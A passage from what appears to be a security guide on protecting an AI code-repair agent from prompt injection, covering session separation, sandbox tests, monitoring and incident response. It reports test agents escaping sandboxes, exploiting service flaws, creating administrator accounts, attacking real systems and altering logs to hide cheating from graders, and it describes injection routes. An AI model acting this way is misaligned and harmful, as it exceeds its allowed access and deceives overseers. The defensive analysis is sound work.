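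Their bug-fixing agent goes further than the design above by using two models. One reads the report and passes on details such as the file, line number and type of bug, and the other writes the fix. The second model never receives the stranger's text, so the stranger cannot use it to tell the model to add a backdoor. But the model also loses the reporter's description of what went wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note a similar loss in a coding agent that is given only a strict summary of outside code, without explanations or examples. The company's repair session reads the whole report, so an engineer has to treat its fix as if a stranger had written it.

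The formats also limit how much can leak. The lookup session can return only 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 different answers, too few to identify one customer among 40,000. But answers from three tasks about the same person could be enough, since 60³ is 216,000, so the standard public replies should not vary with the lookup's answer.

### Why the sessions may not exchange free text

Suppose an attacker ends the bug report with a note to whoever releases the fix, claiming that the maintainers have approved it and that it should go to every server at once. If the repair session passes on a prose summary, even an accurate one may include the note. The release session then reads the instruction in a message from inside the company, so the attack can work without hijacking the repair session.

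*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured this kind of attack in a test system of six agents. Instructions sent in messages between agents, which a filter on incoming text doesn't inspect, succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that spread through the agent coordinating the others succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage, because one compromised agent caused the whole system to fail.

As with FIDES, fixed formats keep out instructions but not false values. An attacker can still make the repair session report the wrong error code, and the lookup session will then read the wrong records, up to its cap. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) warn in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that an attacker could also trick a model into judging a bad code change valid. The test result in the summary therefore has to come from the build server, and the repair session's approval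 should never be enough to release a fix.

### Changing permissions within a session

An agent loses whatever it had worked out when a new session starts, so developers sometimes want to change its permissions partway through a session instead. Meta says this can be safe. In its example, an agent starts with access to the internet and no private data, then makes a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate and gives it access to internal systems.

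Meta doesn't give the details, but the order matters. The harness should close the network connection and remove every tool that sends or changes anything, and only then open the private data. It must never restore what it removed. The stranger's text is still in the context, so anything the session writes afterwards may contain both hostile content and private data. That output can go to a person entitled to see the data, or through a checked format like those in the table.

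The session cannot safely switch back to having network access, because closing a database does not remove the records the model has already read. The switch also does not make it safe for the repair session to deploy its own fix, because an attacker whose text is already in the context can cause an outage without an outside connection.

Sandlock can also tighten permissions during a run, for example by cutting off network access when it detects the test program starting. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, since hostile code can rename itself. Having the harness start the tests as a separate stage with fixed permissions is safer. The developer is still responsible for dividing the task sensibly, because Sandlock enforces the division without evaluating it.

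### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL is an example of a plan-then-execute design, in which the model commits to its steps before it reads any untrusted content. Text hidden in that content can then change the values those steps use, but it cannot add a step.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds a monitor that permits only the planned calls. It proposes judging such an agent by comparing it with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The comparison separates the harm an injection adds from any harm in the plan itself.

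Piet and colleagues judged that all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, would suit a fixed plan. For 699 tasks (81%), an ordinary program could do everything once the plan was ready. The other 161 needed a model to interpret text along the way, for example to decide whether a review was negative, but that model could not add steps. Six people made these judgements without running an agent and assumed that every website offered a complete set of documented functions. In practice, the functions of one forum in the benchmark covered only a third of its tasks.

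The lookup and release sessions can both follow fixed plans. If their steps never vary, an ordinary program can replace the model, which leaves nothing for a prompt injection to hijack. The repair session's steps depend on the report, so it has to keep the ordinary loop and therefore gets neither customer data nor production access.

### What the separation costs

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent that writes and tests a program before contacting the live site. If the program fails, the model may revise it up to three times. The only error messages the model receives are those the trusted interface generates, because a message that repeated text from the site could carry an injection.

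They compared Baya with two ordinary agents on 581 WebArena tasks, and then on 84 attacks from a security benchmark called WASP:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its actions | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Ordinary agent with a browser and site functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Ordinary agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

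Far fewer attacks reached their final goal, at most 5.6% with any model on any site. Baya's higher completion rate is surprising, given CaMeL's losses on professional tasks. Chow and colleagues suggest that Baya does better because named functions are easier to use than clicks and models are good at writing whole programs. Its advantage over the better ordinary agent ranged from 2.4 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the attack tests on a forum, where no attack influenced either agent, Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.1% of the ordinary tasks, while the agent with a browser and site functions completed 91.7%.

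Engineering may be the largest burden. Chow and colleagues built each site's functions by hand, starting from official interfaces that often omitted necessary details, and someone has to update the functions whenever the site changes. The researchers did not report the hours they spent building the functions, and their time and cost figures exclude that work.

If the three sessions added as much per task as Baya did over the ordinary agent with site functions, each task would cost the company about 35 cents more and take about four minutes longer. Over 24,000 tasks, that is $8,460 and 1,600 hours of computer time. Web tasks are only a rough guide to software repair, and the true figures could be lower because the company can reuse one lookup program for every report.

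### The loss after controls

The earlier cap of 5 records per session may be too tight for some bugs. Suppose the company allows 50, and releases each fix to 5% of its servers with an automatic rollback within 15 minutes. With 1.2 hijackings a year, $100 a record and $50,000 for each hour of a full outage, the yearly losses become:

**records: 1.2 × 50 × $100 = $6,000**

**outages: 1.2 × 5% × ¼ hour × $50,000 = $750**

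| Controls | Record losses | Outage losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 million | $480,000 |
| A classifier that halves the hijack rate | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| The record cap and limited release | $6,000 | $750 |
| All of these | $3,000 | $375 |

With $2,400 for investigations, the record cap and limited release bring the expected loss from hijackings to $9,150 a year, or 38 cents a task. The same release limits would reduce the cost of the agent's own mistakes from $960,000 to $1,500. These figures don't include any benefit from splitting the sessions, so they still apply if an attacker gets past the separation.

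The outage figure depends heavily on the monitor. If the monitor missed one bad release in ten and each miss caused an eight-hour outage, the yearly loss from hijackings would be about $48,700 instead of $750.

The record figure is reliable only if hijackings happen separately. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an internal troubleshooting guide that every lookup session reads, and 300 sessions run before anyone notices. Even with each session held to the 50-record cap, they would expose 15,000 customer records, more than a third of the company's total, at a cost of $1.5 million.

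A cap across all sessions limits this. At about 66 tasks a day, 300 sessions take most of five days, so the earlier limit of 200 records a day would hold the loss to 1,000 records, or $100,000. If reaching the limit early in the day also stopped further lookups until someone investigated, the loss would be $20,000. But four hijacked sessions could use up the day's allowance and block legitimate work. For most companies, a day without lookups costs less than losing more records.

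Releases need a shared limit too. If each of the 300 sessions produced a bad fix and the company released the fixes one at a time, the limited outages would still total $187,500. Stopping all releases after two rollbacks would reduce that to $1,250.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha combines similar controls in a reference architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes systems. It has seven technical layers and a governance layer across them, and it assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent:

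| Layer | Nearest control in the three-session design | What the architecture does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate identity for each session | Little |
| Authorisation and admission | Database caps and the release program's checks | Also checks changes in the Kubernetes server, where an agent cannot avoid them |
| Execution isolation | A microVM for the repair session | Accepts gVisor as well as Kata |
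| Network | No connection for lookups, a package mirror for repairs | Sends every tool call through a central gateway |
| Tool mediation | The checking program and a policy for each call | Also blocks a tool if its description has changed since approval |
| Data and secrets | Masked records and fixed formats | Passes summaries between agents as quoted text |
| Runtime detection | No direct counterpart | Ends any sandboxed process that tries to open a credential file |
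| Governance | Engineer approval and shared caps | Also limits spending and model use |

The company should copy the check on tool descriptions. A model reads those descriptions to decide how to use a tool, so an outside supplier could add an instruction to a description months after the company approved the tool. Runtime detection is also worth adding because it may catch an attack that the other layers miss.

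The fixed formats are stronger than the architecture's quoted text. Podala Narasimha separates the agent that reads untrusted logs from the one that plans actions, but the planner still receives a summary in words. He considers marking text as quoted good practice, but relies on later layers to stop a harmful action. In his example, a log entry contains an instruction to shut down a payment service. If the planner follows it, the gateway refuses the call, and if the gateway fails, the Kubernetes server refuses it.

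The architecture requires more work with some cloud providers than with others. Google offers a managed sandbox for agents and Microsoft offers managed Kata isolation, but Amazon's Kubernetes service had neither in late 2026, so its customers had to install and patch their own. Amazon's built-in network rules also cannot filter by site name.

Podala Narasimha tested the architecture only on paper. He listed ten kinds of threat, judged that at least two layers covered each, and worked through four attacks by hand. He reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and no attempt by outsiders to break in. The layers may also be less independent than his example suggests. If one team writes the rules for both the gateway and the server, the same mistake in the list of protected systems could end up in both. The three-session design is also untested as a whole, because the published tests cover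 only some of its parts.

### An order of work

A team whose agent already has all three powers should start by withdrawing its access to customer records and the live service. That takes little time and removes almost all of the expected loss from hijackings. The team can then restore access in stages, with each control in place before the access it protects:

1. Run the agent's code in a new microVM for each task, with no secrets inside and no connections except to the package mirror. The agent can already write and test fixes, at an expected loss of 10 cents a task.
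2. Put backups in a separate account, delay deletions and practise a restore. This also protects the company from its own staff's mistakes.
3. Let the agent submit fixes for review, once the company has a limited release with automatic rollback.
4. Add customer lookups as a separate session from the start, with its own identity, masked fields, fixed formats, and caps per session and per day.
5. Add labels, detailed policies for any remaining tools, and classifiers.

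Podala Narasimha similarly suggests starting with an agent that only reads and proposes, then giving it more freedom one type of action at a time. Classifiers come last because, once the caps and limited release are in place, halving the hijack rate would save less than $5,000 a year.

### When not to deploy the agent

Some jobs require the agent to take instructions from untrusted text. Piet and colleagues give the example of an agent told to read its user's emails and complete every action item in them. Such an agent can't follow a fixed plan, and no label can separate an attacker's requests from the legitimate ones. If the actions could do serious harm, a person should choose them.

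Record caps are adequate only if the organization can tolerate losing a few records. A shelter that holds the addresses of people hiding from violent partners cannot, so its agent should not combine those addresses with untrusted text, no matter how low the cap is.

A company should not let an agent change its live systems if the company has never restored a backup, would learn of a bad release only from its customers, or has nobody with time to review the agent's work. Reviewing the repair agent's work is roughly a full-time job for one engineer. Meta acknowledges that some useful background tasks will not fit its rule because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and it hopes automated oversight will eventually cover them.

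Finally, the agent may not be worth its cost. Reviews ($160,000), expected losses including the agent's own mistakes ($10,650), blocked connections ($9,600) and extra computing ($8,460) come to about $7.90 a task, not counting the engineering work. Reviews account for most of that, and the company would pay for some of them anyway if its own engineers wrote the fixes.

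## Testing the boundary and responding when it fails

The repair agent's loss estimates assume that every control works as intended, which a configuration file cannot prove. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left their machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment had noticed. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

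### Attempting what the agent must not do

A boundary test is a program inside the sandbox that tries a forbidden read, write, connection and privileged call, using data that would do no harm if an attempt succeeded. For the repair agent, the tests could be:

| Attempt | Harmless test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a file of invented text outside the project folder | The program gets none of the text |
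| Write | Create an empty file outside the project folder, and another beside the sandbox's own settings | Neither file exists afterwards |
| Connection | Contact a test server that the company owns but has not approved, by name and by numerical address, and look up its name in DNS | Neither the server nor the company's DNS log for that name records anything |
| Privileged call | Use the agent's own identity to request an invented customer's record and to delete an empty test volume | Both services refuse and log the attempt |

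The company should judge each test by what happened outside the sandbox. The test server's log is better evidence than an error message inside the sandbox, which may mean only that the reply was lost after the request had carried data out. Each test also needs a control run from a machine where the rules permit the action. Without one, a test server that was switched off would make every sandbox look secure.

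A script should test the boundary, because a model may decline to open a forbidden file, and its refusal would look like a working boundary. *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that runs any shell command under the same sandbox mechanisms as the agent's own tool calls. Previously, users had to prompt the agent and watch what happened, which was slow and gave inconsistent results.

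These tests cover only the routes somebody thought of. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, offers a research tool called Sandbox Probe that runs inside a sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it can reach. Comparing that report with the list of resources meant to be accessible may reveal a folder or socket shared by mistake.

The tests also have to cover every stage of a task and every way of starting the agent. GitLab runs some agent jobs, called flows, on build machines. Its *Security considerations* warns that a flow's setup script runs outside the sandbox, and that the access token of whoever started the flow is present when it does. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can influence what that script does. *Security threats in agentic systems*, also from GitLab, adds that flows run in a sandbox, while other ways of running its agents rely mainly on human approval.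 A test that runs inside a flow after setup would miss both the setup script and the agents that run outside flows.

Tests should also confirm that permitted actions work, since people tend to remove a rule that blocks ordinary work. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* reports that the sandbox refused writes to a temporary folder that models routinely use. This led to fragile workarounds, such as copying other projects into the working folder.

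The company should repeat the whole set of tests after every change to the sandbox, its host, the network, the agent's permissions or an add-on. It should also run them on a schedule, perhaps nightly, because another team's change can open a gap without anyone realizing that it affects the agent. In its technical report on the July 2026 escape, OpenAI writes that such gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls still work.

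### Stopping when the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox that passes its tests can later fail to start. GitLab's flows use Anthropic's sandbox runtime. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges to create a sandbox, the flow runs anyway by default. The job log shows a warning, but the network rules do not apply, so the job can reach any destination its machine can reach.

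GitLab calls this a "graceful fallback" because flows keep working, but security engineers call it failing open. The alternative, failing closed, is to stop work when a safeguard cannot start. In GitLab, an administrator or the owner of a top-level group can tick a box to make any flow without a sandbox fail before the agent runs.

Projects cannot turn this requirement off in their configuration files, but they may still be able to bypass it. The requirement only checks for the runtime's command, and a project that supplies its own machine image or setup script controls which program runs under that name. GitLab advises restricting outbound traffic where jobs run without the sandbox, for example with a firewall on the host, and this is worth doing even when the requirement is on. The company can test the requirement by removing the runtime from a test image and confirming that the job stops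 before the agent receives any data.

Failing closed makes the sandbox's own faults more disruptive. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), a change to the default configuration in June stopped flows from starting whenever the sandbox was on. For teams in that position, going back to the last configuration that worked with the sandbox, or letting people do the urgent tasks, is safer than switching the sandbox off. A day without the repair agent would delay about 66 bug reports, which most companies could tolerate.

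### How much a clean result is worth

One refusal is enough to test a deterministic rule until something changes, but probabilistic safeguards need many trials. Even if a safeguard passes every trial, its actual failure rate could still be high enough to cause damage.

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

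**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

In the invented example, the repair agent receives 24 hostile reports a year. If 1% of them succeeded, there would be 0.24 hijackings a year. With full access, each hijacking costs about $4.4 million, so the expected loss would be about $1.06 million a year despite the perfect test. The 50-record cap and the limited release would reduce that to about $1,800.

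The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future attacks. In an outside evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode, no attack succeeded in 720 trials, which gives an upper limit of 0.4%. But the trials were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario provide little evidence about a new one. Counting each scenario as one trial raises the limit to about 4%. The attacks that a researcher published in August 2026 succeeded far more often than that.

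An adapting attacker violates both assumptions. They learn from each refusal, drop what failed and reuse what works, so their success rate can rise far above that of earlier trials. OpenAI's timeline has a small example. The company had rebuilt a package service that its agents had compromised, and on 6 July 2026 three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents reached the internet less than two days later.

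Testing is more informative when skilled testers have a fixed period to adapt, and the company reports how long they tried and what they could not break. However, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter the results of current methods. The company should therefore compare test results with logs from the agent's ordinary work.

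### How test agents reached outside systems in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed its escape, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs. It reported on 30 July that six had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 real systems, and the model obtained a security company's credentials, which gave it further access to the company's infrastructure. The remaining case compromised a company's internet-facing application.

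Anthropic lacked one layer, the network restriction, because of a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It is expanding its continuous monitoring, improving its investigation tools and checking its vendors more rigorously.

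At OpenAI, the agents got past the network restriction by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared package service. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

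OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Independent network controls apply at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

Anthropic's case was a configuration error in which someone left open a path that the design required to be closed. A connection test from inside the sandbox can find such an error in seconds. In OpenAI's case, an isolation layer failed. A flaw in such a layer can go undiscovered even when every setting is correct and every routine test passes, so the company needs another layer that does not share the flaw, as well as monitoring that detects when the first layer has failed.

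A real incident can involve both an unknown flaw and excessive access. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the package service. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, points out that the whole escalation ran through that service, which had broader access than it needed. Narrower access might have contained the effects of the flaw even though nobody knew about it.

Other laboratories' tests have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* mentions that OpenAI disclosed separate cases that occurred in outside companies' test environments.

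The models' own judgement did not reliably stop them from attacking real systems. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the systems were real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### From the first alarm to a clean restart

**Logs** have to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any log deletion. The harness, the proxy, the customer database and the release program can each send entries to a separate account, where investigators can compare them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records changed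 the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

Monitoring has to cover sequences of actions. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary alone. The breach appears only when someone examines them together. For the repair agent, monitoring should treat a refused connection just after the agent installs a new package as more suspicious than either event alone.

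**A planted false credential** gives a clearer alarm. The company leaves a key that opens nothing in a place where the agent has no reason to look, and alerts the security team whenever anyone tries to use it. False alarms are rare because no legitimate task needs the key. If each sandbox has a different key, the alarm also identifies the session. The alarm would also catch an agent that finds and uses a key with no attacker involved, as happened at PocketOS. It will not catch an attacker who never touches the decoy. OpenAI is adding decoy tripwires to its research systems.

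**An emergency stop** should work from outside the agent. One command should end the agent's sessions, cut their connections and halt pending releases. The person on call needs the authority to use it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary.

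OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. For the repair agent, a mistaken half-hour pause would delay only one or two tasks. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation when nobody responds. It says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement knowing what the agents had done, so it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident.

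**Revoking tokens** comes next, because stopping the agent does not cancel credentials it has copied elsewhere. The company should revoke short-lived tokens rather than wait for them to expire, and replace every longer-lived key the session could have used. It also has to look for access the agent created for itself. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made.

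Responders should save the sandbox's disk, and its memory if possible, as evidence before they delete the sandbox. They should keep the copy in storage that no agent can reach. They can then build a new sandbox from an image that predates the attack, correct the cause of the failure and repeat the boundary tests. If the agent has already released a fix, the company should roll that back too.

Agents can escape again after a company rebuilds the service they exploited. OpenAI preserved and rebuilt its package service on 5 and 6 July, blocked the flaw that agents had used, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, then used a separate flaw to get past the network controls. Other agents later regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. OpenAI eventually removed the service from that environment.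 A component that has failed should stay disconnected until the company has limited what another flaw in it could expose.

**The last step is to search for every session that read the same content.** If a hidden instruction in a bug report hijacked one session, others may have read the same report, a copy of it, or a note that the hijacked session saved to memory. The logs must therefore record an identifier for each item an agent reads. Investigators should also search for the same author and similar wording, because attackers edit their text. The company must then review the fixes, messages and stored notes from each session it finds.

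Such a search can be quick if the records exist. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so a company cannot count on outsiders to report what its agent has done to them.

The company should rehearse and time all these steps. It should also prepare any AI tools its investigators will need. During the breach, Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends choosing and vetting such a model in advance.

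### What an assessor can check now

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Appendix A of their guidance adds the ordinary security measures an organisation needs before introducing an agent, such as credentials that expire when a job ends, controls on third-party software and regular tests of the incident response plan. The guidance sets no pass marks, so an assessor has to decide what evidence is enough.

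Many organisations already undergo audits against SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Its controls apply to computer systems in general, but several match the agencies' advice closely:

| Five Eyes practice | Existing SP 800-53 control | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent the minimum access | AC-6, least privilege | A refused privileged call that used the agent's own identity |
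| Isolate and segment agents | SC-7, boundary protection; SC-39, process isolation | Dated read, write and connection tests from inside the sandbox |
| Fail safe by default | SC-24, fail in known state | A job that stopped after a tester removed the sandbox software |
| Deny agents write access to logs | AU-9, protection of audit information | A refused attempt to change a log entry |
| Detect unusual behaviour | SI-4, system monitoring; SC-26, decoys | The time between the use of a planted key and the alert |
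| Test the response to a compromised agent | IR-3, incident response testing | The latest drill, with the time taken to stop the agent and revoke its tokens |
| Conduct red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers | CA-8, penetration testing | Who the testers were, how long they could adapt and what they broke |

The assessor should ask to see some of these tests run live, because the configuration may have changed since earlier results. The agencies would confine agents to low-risk work, and passing every test would not make the repair agent's work low-risk.

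NIST also writes overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes its project to write overlays for AI. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

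The project's five proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. As of 2 December 2026, NIST's project page had no draft of either. It had an August 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. A vendor therefore cannot yet demonstrate compliance with a NIST overlay for agents, and an assessor who encounters a claim of compliance should ask which existing controls the vendor has tested.
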